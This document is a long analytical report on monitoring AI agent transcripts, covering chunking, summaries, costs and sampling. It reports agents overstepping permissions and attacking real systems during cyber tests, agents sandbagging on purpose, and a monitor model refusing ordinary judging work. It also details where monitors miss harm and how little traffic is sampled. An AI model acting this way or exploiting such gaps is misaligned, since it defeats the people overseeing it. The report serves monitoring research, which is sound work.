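The first prompt describes the task as neutral log parsing, partly to prevent refusals. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused all requests to judge split-payment transcripts below 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of requests to judge longer ones, apparently because it misread the task as a request to help with money laundering.

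With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap of more than 1.5 for most violations, even above 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models in the study got better at detecting the wrong budget. The weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations. The ledger sometimes described split payments so neutrally that the second call didn't classify the pattern as a problem.

However, the comparison is biased towards the ledger, because each ledger prompt specified what to check, such as the recipient or the user's restriction, while the ordinary prompt listed only general signs of bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from that hint, and a fairer test would give the same hint to a single-call monitor. For three of the violations, the first call also returned a pass or fail verdict, so the second call had little left to judge. A developer who doesn't know in advance which rule an agent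 will break would need a ledger for each rule.

### Three payments of $3,100

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, but to pay no supplier more than $9,000 in total without approval. The agent makes three payments of $3,100 to the same supplier. Together they break the rule, but less obviously than a single payment of $9,300 would.

| Position in the transcript | Event | Running total |
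|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | The owner sets the $9,000 limit | $0 |
| 12,000 tokens | The agent pays $3,100 | $3,100 |
| 31,000 tokens | The agent pays $3,100 | $6,200 |
| 52,000 tokens | The agent pays $3,100 | $9,300 |

Each payment looks harmless when a monitor checks it alone, but the third one takes the total over the limit. Ordinary software can add up the payments during the run and hold the third one until the owner approves it.

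The split-payment ledger in *Paranoid Monitors* has no line for the total or the limit. The second call would receive three payments of $3,100 without an explanation of why they mattered, which may be why it sometimes gave low scores. Adding the total and the owner's exact words would probably help. The wording matters because the same three payments would be fine if the owner had limited only the size of each payment.

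A running total also depends on complete entries. If the first call overlooks the middle payment, the total is $6,200 and nobody receives a warning. If the supplier appears under two names, the ledger might hold two totals, both below the limit.

A monitor sometimes detects a problem but has nowhere to record it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model scored test conversations on whether the agent had understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic quality gate passed every conversation.

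In 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about faulty baskets or order confirmations, but it filed 113 of them under the brand's tone because no category fitted. The gate didn't use these scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed check. The customers took only five to nine turns, so the length of the conversations wasn't the main problem.

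### Rules that get lost on the way

In a multi-agent system, a rule can disappear before it reaches the agent that should follow it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete nothing outside the login code, which becomes "clean up irrelevant files". If a monitor reads only the transcript of the agent that received the second version, the agent appears to be following instructions even when it makes a harmful deletion.

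*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this loss on 600 office tasks. In each task, the user asked for some preparation but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent could draft a referral letter but not fax it. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% when supervisors delegated the work to other agents. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

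Xu and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro read complete transcripts and decide whether the user's limit had reached the agent that acted. On 132 human-labelled cases, it found 83% of the lost limits, and 96% of its alarms were correct. This is fairly good evidence that a model can follow a rule from agent to agent. But the model received the rule separately and didn't have to find it in the transcript.

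They then compared two ways to enforce the limits. The first derived a list of permissions from the user's original request, kept it outside the team, and checked every tool call against it. This reduced unauthorised actions for all six model combinations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. The second had each agent pass the permissions to the next. The agents tightened them so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required.

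Claude Code has the same difficulty when its main agent delegates work to a subagent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the main agent's instructions replace the user's message in the subagent's session, so every task looks fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions when the main agent delegates the work, and reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its results.

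A rule can also disappear from a single agent's record. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a limit such as "don't push until I review" may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends putting firm limits in the settings, where software enforces them before the classifier runs.

### When the user changes the task

Users can change the task partway through a run, so the original request isn't always the right standard. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to correct the tax calculation, then halfway through tells it to leave that and fix the delivery charges instead. A monitor that compares the agent's work only with the first request would treat the rest of the run as drift. But if it accepted every change of direction, it would miss an agent that abandoned the tax work without being told to.

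*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in the agent's overall goal that no authenticated source has authorised. An agent fixing a login bug can also update a related security library without drifting, because its goal is still to fix the bug. If it starts speeding up unrelated database queries without authorisation, it has drifted. A monitor using this definition has to check both whether the goal changed and where the change came from, because the owner can authorise new work but text on a web page can't.

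Even a real message from the user may not authorise what the agent does next. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt to correct this, but found no version that improved the results overall.

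Tests that use obvious dangers can easily miss this weakness. In the study where the classifier caught 89% of planted commands, Anthropic found that the block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so blocking them didn't require working out what an earlier message permitted.

Under Claude Code's current rules, a user's message overrides an ordinary block only if it describes the exact action. A request to "force-push this branch" counts, but a general request to tidy up doesn't. Some prohibitions apply whatever the user says.

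*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a monitor should treat a revised task as a new one, with a new list of things to finish and an empty memory. This makes sense for the goal, but it could erase rules that still apply. An owner who switches the task from tax to delivery charges hasn't withdrawn the instruction to leave the tests unchanged, and a new task shouldn't reset the total already paid to a supplier. It would be safer to record who gave each instruction, when it took effect and which earlier instruction it replaced. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* doesn't test its proposal, because the task stays the same throughout every run in its collection. *MasDrift* also keeps the user's permissions fixed.

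### Tests of monitors on goal drift

Direct evidence on how well monitors detect goal drift is thin, and no study seems to have tested them on very long transcripts in which the user legitimately changes the task. The most direct test is the one by He and colleagues. Their monitor, RGE, checks whether an agent stays within its role, pursues the user's goal and bases its actions on evidence. A language model first lists what the task requires, then fills in a form after every step. Ordinary code turns the answers into a deviation score, uₜ, and adds it to a running score, sₜ:

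sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The constant γ makes older deviations count for less. If γ were 0.8 and three steps in a row each scored 0.3, the running score would rise from 0.3 to 0.54 and then to 0.73. Several small deviations can therefore trigger an alarm even if none of them would alone.

He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs of desktop, finance and medical-records tasks. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as the language model, its F1 score for drift, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 93% in all three areas, and it flagged at most 4.2% of the harmless runs. When they kept a transcript but swapped in a different task, the suspicion scores rose as they should. This is good evidence that RGE compares the agent's work with the task instead of just reacting to odd steps.

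RGE did much worse on runs where the agent looked busy but left something unfinished, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the work was done. Its median score on these was 18.2%. It did best on desktop tasks, where the screen often shows that a job is complete. The runs averaged only 7.9 steps, so even the good results are weak evidence of how RGE would perform on a session of 500,000 tokens.

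Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor to correct drift during search tasks. At each check, the supervisor quickly decides whether to step in, and reasons at length only if it decides to. Before training, it raised a single agent's results by 1.84 points but made a team of five agents do worse. After training, it raised the single agent's results by 6.66 points and the team's by 5.34. These figures measure task success, which a supervisor can improve without detecting drift accurately. The training rewarded it for finding moments when stepping in would change the result, whether or not the agent had drifted.

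Many more studies measure drift in the working agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drift under pressure from material in their context. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. The most capable models exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs, although most of the tasks could be finished without doing so. Cao and colleagues detected violations by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls prepared for that task. A monitor of ordinary work has no such list, so these rates measure how often agents overstep when tempted, but not how often a monitor would notice.

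## Reading a long transcript in parts

A monitor that overlooks an action among 800,000 tokens might notice it among 10,000, so developers can try to avoid context rot by cutting the transcript into chunks and giving the monitor one chunk at a time. But this can make it harder to keep track of goals and rules, because a user's instruction and the action that breaks it are often in different chunks. Developers can carry information from one chunk to another in several ways, each of which loses different information.

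### Separate and overlapping chunks

The simplest method treats every chunk as if it were a complete transcript:

1. Software cuts the transcript into chunks of a fixed length.
2. The monitor scores each chunk in a separate call, with the same prompt.
3. The highest chunk score becomes the score for the whole transcript.

An 800,000-token transcript splits into 80 chunks of 10,000 tokens, and the 80 monitor calls can run at the same time. Chunking removes text before and after an action, whereas the repeated checks that Martin and Roger tried kept all the earlier text.

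The monitor can't connect events in different chunks. For example, the shop owner's $9,000 limit per supplier and the three $3,100 payments that together broke it would fall into four different chunks of 10,000 tokens, none of which shows a violation on its own. Adding the owner's instruction to every prompt would help the monitor catch violations of a simple ban, such as one on deleting tests, but it wouldn't help here because each payment is well below the limit.

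Overlapping chunks share some text with their neighbours. If each chunk has 10,000 tokens and a new one starts every 8,000, any passage of up to 2,000 tokens, such as a short command and its result, appears whole in at least one chunk. The monitor reads about a quarter more text, in 100 chunks instead of 80. Overlap doesn't solve the supplier problem either, since even the two closest payments are 19,000 tokens apart.

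### Chunks against a single reading

A small experiment compared reading a transcript in independent chunks with reading it all at once. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, METR's collection of labelled agent runs. The set included 293 harmless transcripts and 260 that showed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Most of the sandbagging agents had been told to underperform, but the monitor read the transcripts with that instruction removed.

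The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each transcript from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. It read every transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. The table shows how many of the bad transcripts missed in the whole-transcript reading were caught in the chunked reading.

| What the agent did | Share of the single reading's misses caught in chunks |
|---|---|
| Left part of the problem unsolved | About 93% |
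| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the work | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Slightly more caught |
| Reasoned about things the task didn't need | None (both methods missed all 53) |
| Gave up with resources left | None (both methods missed all 17) |

The single reading did better on only one transcript. This is striking because the model can take in a million tokens and, in OpenAI's own tests, had found a planted sentence anywhere in that window. A plausible explanation is that the agents' sandbagging was concentrated in a few messages, which a chunk separates from the rest of the transcript, but the experiment didn't measure this.

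Shorter inputs may not explain the whole gain. Chunks also did better on the shorter transcripts, and both methods caught more of the refusals in longer ones. A monitor that reads in chunks has several chances to give a score of 50, so it might catch more simply because it tries more often. On the other hand, it raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, which suggests that it wasn't just flagging more of everything. (With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.)

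The 70 transcripts in the last two rows make up more than a quarter of all the bad ones. Both methods gave them scores close to 0, so a lower threshold would not have caught them. GPT-4.1 mini is also an old model, and the experiment tried only one chunk length and one family of misconduct. The experiment is a reason to test chunking, but it doesn't establish how much a current monitor would gain from it.

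### How false alarms accumulate

Each chunk is another chance to flag a harmless transcript, just as each step is for AgentForesight. With 80 independent checks and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, the monitor would flag 7.7% of harmless transcripts (1 − 0.999⁸⁰).

To keep the false-alarm rate for whole transcripts at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 8,000. This is hard to verify, because a developer would need to test the monitor on around 24,000 independent harmless chunks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it was this accurate.

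Checks on chunks of the same transcript are rarely independent. For example, an authorised security test might look suspicious in twenty chunks, so false alarms cluster in fewer transcripts. With 80 chunks per transcript and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk, the share of harmless transcripts flagged could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same few transcripts, to 8%, if no transcript had more than one. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on whole transcripts, split into chunks exactly as they will be in use.

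Reading in chunks also gives a monitor several chances to catch harm that appears more than once. If a monitor has a 60% chance of recognising the harm in any one chunk, and three chunks contain it, the chance of at least one alarm is 94% (1 − 0.4³). If only one chunk contains the harm, the monitor has one chance to catch it, while the other 79 chunks can still produce false alarms.

A developer could require two flagged chunks before raising an alarm. In the example with independent checks, this would cut the false-positive rate from 7.7% to 0.3%, but the monitor would miss any harm that fits within one chunk. Averaging the scores could also hide such harm. On a scale of 1 to 10, one chunk with a score of 10 and 79 chunks with a score of 1 average only 1.1. It may be better to keep the sensitive first check and have a second monitor reread each flagged chunk with the surrounding text.

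### Running summaries

A monitor can also carry notes from one chunk to the next. It reads the first chunk and writes a short summary. For each later chunk, it judges the new text together with the summary, then rewrites the summary. In the supplier example, the summary would hold the owner's limit and the amount paid so far, so the monitor could raise an alarm when it reached the third payment. The ledger in *Paranoid Monitors* holds similar notes, but a model fills it in after reading the whole transcript at once.

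The calls have to run in order, so this is slower than reading the chunks separately. The monitor must also choose what to keep in the summary before it has read the later chunks that show which details matter. An agent might create a login key in chunk 3 as a normal part of its work and misuse it in chunk 60. By then, the summary may no longer mention the key.

Mistakes in the summary are more serious than omissions because the monitor treats them as facts in later calls. For example, if it misreads the owner's limit in the first chunk and records the wrong limit in the summary, it will use that limit when it reads later chunks.

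| Chunk | What happened | Summary passed to the next chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner limits payments to any supplier to $9,000 in total | Any single payment above $9,000 needs approval |
| 2 | The agent pays $3,100 | One payment, within the limit |
| 4 | The agent pays $3,100 | Two payments, both within the limit |
| 6 | The agent pays $3,100 | Three payments, all within the limit |

Only the first entry is a misreading. The later judgements follow correctly from what the monitor received, so a developer who checked the call for chunk 6 would find no error in its reasoning. Running that call five times and taking a vote wouldn't help, because all five runs would start from the same wrong limit.

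A link to the source makes such an error much easier to find. If the summary entry about the limit included the number of the turn in which the owner set it, a person or another model could open that turn and see the words "in total". A reviewer can use these links to check the two or three entries that a verdict depends on without rereading 800,000 tokens. However, links don't prevent misreadings, and they can't restore what the summary left out.

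### Summaries of summaries

In hierarchical summarisation, the monitor summarises each chunk separately, then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one or a few remain. With groups of ten, 80 chunks produce 80 summaries, then 8, then 1. The monitor judges the remaining summary or summaries in a final call.

Each detail goes through far fewer rewritings in layered summaries than in a running summary. If each rewriting has a 99% chance of preserving a detail from the first chunk, the detail has a 97% chance of surviving three layers of summaries, but only a 45% chance of surviving 80 versions of a running summary. The actual risk of losing a detail varies between rewritings, and an instruction to copy the user's rules word for word should reduce it in both methods.

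However, a model that summarises chunk 2 on its own doesn't have the owner's limit. It might reasonably write that the agent paid an invoice and leave out the amount, which no later layer could recover. A running summary works better here because the monitor already has the rule when it reaches the payment.

The instruction given to the summariser may greatly affect what the summary keeps. In a small informal test, GPT-4o-mini was given only a neutral request to summarise. It often dropped a safety-relevant fact, and it lost more when it summarised its own summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the fact in most cases, but once it described an urgent risk as "low urgency". That summary would be worse for a reviewer than one that omitted the risk, because it gives them a reason to stop looking.

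#### How Anthropic uses them

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company uses layered summaries in offline monitoring of its own agents. Two language-model monitors first flag suspicious activity. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and uses a hierarchical summarization tool to find the most concerning actions. Researchers read about 50 of the resulting records each week and decide which to escalate.

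According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. These losses can't be attributed to the summaries alone, because the same stage includes the other filters.

GovAI had earlier pointed out that Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged test attacks, but not how often those attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. The difference matters because the second stage drops some of the attacks that the first monitor flags. If the first monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and the second stage passes on 40% of those, people see only 36% of all bad transcripts.

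Mowshowitz argues that losing true positives would probably be tolerable if the losses were random, since an agent that kept misbehaving would eventually be caught. Predictable losses would be much worse, and summaries could well cause them, because a model that describes one kind of misconduct in neutral terms is likely to do so again.

Anthropic has also described summarizing summaries of separate interactions to detect harm that is visible only in aggregate. Its example is a click farm, where one session may look harmless but a summary of hundreds of similar sessions can reveal fake clicking on a large scale. The monitor receives a list of possible harms, along with instructions to flag obvious harm that isn't on the list.

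### Gathering evidence across steps

A monitor can avoid some of the problems with summaries by collecting original passages:

1. A model reads each chunk and copies out passages that bear on a list of questions, with their turn numbers.
2. Software puts the passages in order.
3. Another model reads them together, opens the surrounding text where necessary and gives a verdict.

For the supplier payments, the last model would receive the owner's exact words about the limit and the records of all three payments, perhaps on a single page, so it wouldn't rely on a paraphrase. But it might never see a passage that the first model didn't copy. A quotation can also mislead without its context, for example if the first model copies an instruction to delete a file but not the user's correction in the next message.

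The first model can be cheaper than the second, because it does most of the reading while the second makes the difficult judgement. In one set of experiments that divided the work this way, the pair did much better than the weaker model alone, and the weaker model still did most of the computing.

Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution, the method from *LongRCA Bench*, also returns to the original text after using summaries to find suspicious steps. It did better than a single reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging evidence from a fairly recent model, although the runs it was tested on were already known to have failed.

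Monitors need a separate way to detect missing actions. When the shop's tax code went untested, for example, there was no faulty test run for a model to quote. To find the omission, the monitor would have to search every chunk for a test run and record each search that found nothing. Without those records, a list of suspicious quotations would look the same whether the tests had never run or the monitor had never looked for them.

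### Labels that lead back to the transcript

AISI and the company Meridian Labs have built software that applies the idea of source links to entire runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software turns a finished transcript into a timeline for human reviewers. It is meant to help them understand a long run and choose which parts to read, and it doesn't judge whether an agent misbehaved.

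Transect numbers each output of the main agent. Ordinary code then extracts facts that the transcript records, such as token use, messages from the human operator, and the points where the agent condensed its context. Language models label what the agent was doing, using categories that the evaluators define beforehand. Everything appears on the same timeline, and a reviewer can trace any label or event to its source turns.

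Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent delegated to sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge. It labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and the final label was the most common of the five. Each time, it read the output along with up to three outputs on either side. This resembles reading in overlapping chunks. Unlike in a running summary, an error in one label doesn't automatically pass to the next.

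In the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch setting up tools and permissions, then alternated between building and testing, and finished with repeated rounds of writing and review. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. Only two of the 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. In both, the researchers found that the agent had already proposed its method and was delegating some theoretical work on it.

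That doesn't prove the agent had few ideas, because each output could receive only one main label and the judge may have missed hypotheses in outputs that were mostly about something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. A monitor that labels misconduct in the same way could overlook a brief violation inside a long stretch of legitimate work.

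The judge gave the same research label all five times for 81.7% of the outputs. For the rest, Transect shows how much the answers differed. For example, if four answers match and one differs, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the disagreement is 40%. Reviewers can then see which labels are unstable, but a model can also make the same mistake five times. The researchers had no independent expert labels for this run, so they could measure the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

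They also traced how agents used each other's files and found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written. In one, a sub-agent told to fix five major and four minor problems in the paper opened the review that listed them. All five judgements were that it was responding to the review, but a reviewer would still have to check its later edits to find out whether it had fixed the problems. For 558 of the 922 cases, Transect could not determine why the agent had opened the file.

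## What monitoring costs

Transect's judge labelled 580 outputs five times each, so a single run took 2,900 judgements. A monitor that reads the whole run at once makes only one judgement, but its input is much longer. Reading the same transcript can cost 40 times as much with one method as with another.

### Tokens in and tokens out

Developers pay for language models by the token. Input, the text a model reads, is cheaper than output, the text it writes, and the reasoning before a verdict counts as output. The bill for monitoring one transcript is therefore:

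cost = checks × (tokens read per check × input price + tokens written per check × output price)

*Claude Opus 4.8*, an online guide for developers, gives Anthropic's list price for that model as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 dates from mid-2026 and is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it is a realistic example because the company has used it to monitor its own agents. At these prices, reading an 800,000-token transcript once costs $4.00 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 2.5 cents, so a developer would save little by limiting the monitor's reasoning.

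Reasoning can cost more than reading when each check is small. If a monitor checks each tool call separately and reads 2,000 new tokens each time, the reading costs one cent and the same amount of reasoning still costs 2.5 cents. The monitor also receives its instructions again with every check. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, they double the input of each small check but add only 0.25% to the long reading.

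Anthropic offers discounts for batches of requests that can wait, which suits offline monitoring. It also offers discounts for prompt caching, in which it keeps text it has already processed so it can reuse the work.

### Rereading the run at every check

Suppose a monitor checks a run every m tokens and reads everything so far each time, much as AgentForesight does after every step. It reads m tokens at the first check, 2m at the next, and so on up to the full length, N. The total is:

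m(1 + 2 + … + N/m) = N²/2m + N/2

With many checks, the N/2 term is small and the total is about N²/2m. If the monitor checks an 800,000-token session every 10,000 tokens, it makes 80 checks and reads 32.4 million tokens, 40.5 times as many as in a single reading. Because N is squared, doubling the session's length almost quadruples the number of tokens read.

Caching greatly reduces the cost, since most of the input is text the monitor has read before. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, 800,000 tokens cost full price and the other 31.6 million cost a tenth of that. The total is equivalent to 3.96 million tokens at full price, or about five readings of the transcript.

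The table compares the costs of monitoring one 800,000-token transcript at Opus 4.8 prices. It assumes the monitor writes 1,000 tokens per check, plus 1,000 whenever it rewrites a running summary, and it doesn't count the tokens in the instructions.

| Method | Checks | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole transcript | 1 | 800,000 | $4.03 |
| Separate chunks of 10,000 tokens | 80 | 800,000 | $6.00 |
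| The same chunks with a running summary | 80 | 879,000 | $8.40 |
| Everything so far, every 10,000 tokens | 80 | 32.4 million | $164.00 |
| The same, with repeated text at a tenth of the price | 80 | 32.4 million | $21.80 |

Reading a transcript in chunks or using summaries costs more than a single reading of the whole, mainly because the monitor writes more. Both methods are far cheaper than full rereading, so a developer could have the monitor read the transcript once in full and once in chunks for about $10.

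Checking less often also lowers the cost. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript every 100,000 tokens makes only eight checks, and with caching its input costs $5.40. But an agent could then do harm and continue for almost 100,000 tokens before the next check.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what share of its computing goes to monitoring. Comparing the monitor's input with the agent's gives a rough estimate, because the agent also rereads its own record at each step. If the 800,000-token session grew by 2,000 tokens at each of 400 steps, the agent read about 160 million tokens in total. At the same prices and with the same discount for repeated text, that input cost about $84. Having a monitor read the transcript once would add about 5%, and having it reread the whole transcript after every 10,000 new tokens would add about 25%.

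These percentages would be higher for an agent that condenses its context, because it rereads less, and lower with a cheaper monitor. They also leave out the cost of what the agent writes. A supervisor that makes the agents more efficient can save more than it costs, as SupervisorAgent did.

### Time that agents spend waiting

An online monitor that must approve an action before it happens also slows the agent down. If the monitor writes 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds. Eighty such checks would add about 27 minutes, and checking each of 400 tool calls would add more than two hours, not counting the time the monitor spends reading.

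The agent could keep working while the monitor reads, but then a warning might come after the damage is done. Developers can also make the agent wait only for risky actions. For example, it can open a file at once but must wait for approval to delete one. If one call in ten needs approval, the two hours shrink to about 13 minutes.

By October 2024, Anthropic planned to divide monitoring by speed, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Fast classifiers would score a reply while the model was still writing it. Slower and more expensive checks would run afterwards, when they couldn't delay the user.

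Adding a monitor late can cause much longer delays. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It did so partly to build a classifier that watches for escape attempts. Some of that training was still paused at the end of August because people had to review the environments by hand.

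### Why groups cost more

A monitor that reads every agent's transcript reads the same messages several times. Suppose nine agents each send 20 messages of 1,000 tokens to all the others. The messages total 180,000 tokens, but each one appears in all nine transcripts, so the monitor reads 1.62 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that costs $8.10, compared with $0.90 for reading each message once. If every agent writes to every other agent, this cost grows with the square of the number of agents.

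Ordinary software can remove the duplicates before the monitor starts. It should compare the copies first, because a message that lost a sentence on the way to one agent may have caused the failure. The monitor then needs one copy of each message and a note of any differences.

Comparing agents with each other is even more expensive. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs. If each transcript has the average *Interlock* length of 84,292 tokens, reading all 1,200 once costs about $506. Reading them in every possible pair costs about $606,000, because the monitor reads each transcript 1,199 times.

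Even this wouldn't catch everything. A monitor found the shop's untested tax code only when it combined three transcripts, and 1,200 agents make about 287 million possible groups of three.

It makes more sense to compare only agents that exchanged messages or worked on the same files, which software can identify from the logs. This could miss agents that affect each other in other ways, for instance by drawing on the same budget. The developer could also have a model write a 1,000-token summary of each transcript and then look for patterns across the summaries. That would cost about $542, which is $36 more than reading the transcripts once, but it works only if the summaries keep the details that matter.

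### A cheap model before an expensive one

In two-stage monitoring, a cheap model reads every transcript and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic's 2024 plan gave the example of Claude 3 Haiku scanning content and Claude 3.5 Sonnet analysing whatever looked suspicious.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts of 800,000 tokens. The strong model would charge $4,000 to read them all. A model at a tenth of the price reads them for $400 and passes on 5%, or 50 transcripts, which the strong model reads for $200. The total is $600, or 15% of the original bill. In general, the bill as a share of the strong model's is:

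relative cost = price of the cheap model ÷ price of the strong model + share passed on

The cost can't fall below 10% unless the cheap model becomes cheaper or reads less, so passing on 1% instead of 5% would save only another four percentage points.

The saving lowers recall, because both stages have to flag a bad transcript for it to be caught. If each model would catch 90% of bad transcripts when reading everything, the two stages together catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if their errors are independent, 90% if they miss the same transcripts, and 80% if they miss entirely different ones. Missing the same transcripts therefore does less harm here than when two monitors read in parallel.

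A developer can recover some recall by lowering the cheap model's threshold for flagging a transcript. If the cheap model sent 10% of transcripts to the strong model and caught 97% of the bad ones, the pair would catch about 87%, and the cost would rise from 15% to 20%. The strong model can discard false alarms, but it never receives the transcripts that the cheap model clears.

Splitting transcripts into chunks can eliminate the saving from screening with a cheap model. If the cheap model flags 5% of chunks and each transcript has 80 of them, about 98% of transcripts will contain a flagged chunk, assuming the flags are independent. If a strong model then reads each of those transcripts in full, the total cost, including the cheap model's pass, is 108% of the cost of using the strong model on everything. Having the strong model read only the flagged chunks and the text around them avoids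 this.

#### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has used two stages on a very large scale. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, partly because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of these contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August.

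Anthropic then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

If the transcripts had the average *Interlock* length, reading all 481 million once at the Opus 4.8 list price would cost about $203 million, while reading only the 9.2 million would cost $3.9 million. The real transcripts may have been much shorter or longer, and Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same for any average length that both sets shared. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubted that many other developers could run such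 a search, even with that saving.

Finding the four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found others. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and an initial scan for internet access would miss harm that left no sign of such access.

### What sampling misses

Sampling is cheaper still. A monitor that reads a random 1% of sessions costs 1% as much as one that reads them all. Sampling works well for common problems. If agents skip a required test in one session out of 100, a sample of 1,000 sessions will contain about ten examples, enough to show the developer that something is wrong.

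Reading only a sample of sessions is likely to miss rare problems. If a monitor reads 0.2% of sessions and recognises 90% of the bad ones it reads, it has a 0.18% chance of catching any particular bad session. Its recall on test transcripts may look excellent, but almost no bad sessions reach it.

If a monitor reads a random share p of all sessions, it is more likely to read at least one bad session when the bad behavior is repeated across sessions. With k bad sessions, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

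| Share of sessions read | Chance of reading at least one of 10 bad sessions | Bad sessions needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 9 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 0.2% | 2% | about 1,150 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | about 11,500 |

In AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of one challenge, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. AISI would have had to read a fifth of those runs, chosen at random, to have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

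### How much Anthropic reads

The same blog post reports how much of its internal traffic Anthropic monitored offline as of mid-July 2026. A completion is the output of a single call to a model.

| Traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | The completion | 100% |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | The completion | 5% |
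| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the completion | 0.02%, not applied consistently |

Cost probably explains part of this pattern. A completion contains only new text, so a monitor can read every completion without processing any text twice. The prompt contains the agent's earlier record, which the software resends at each step. In the 400-step session, a monitor that read the prompt at every step would receive about 160 million tokens. Reading it at only a quarter of the steps would still take about 40 million tokens, or 50 times the length of the transcript.

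Each call's prompt includes earlier steps, so a monitor that reads a sample of calls can read more of a session than the sampling rate suggests. The monitor that reads prompts eventually received about half of all tokens from agent software. Even at a sampling rate of 0.2%, a monitor has a 55% chance of reading at least one call in a 400-call session. But if the harm happens halfway through, only the 200 later calls would show it, and the chance of reading one of those is 33%. If the harm happens in the last call, the chance is 0.2%. The monitor must also detect the harm in a long prompt, where context rot makes it easier to miss.

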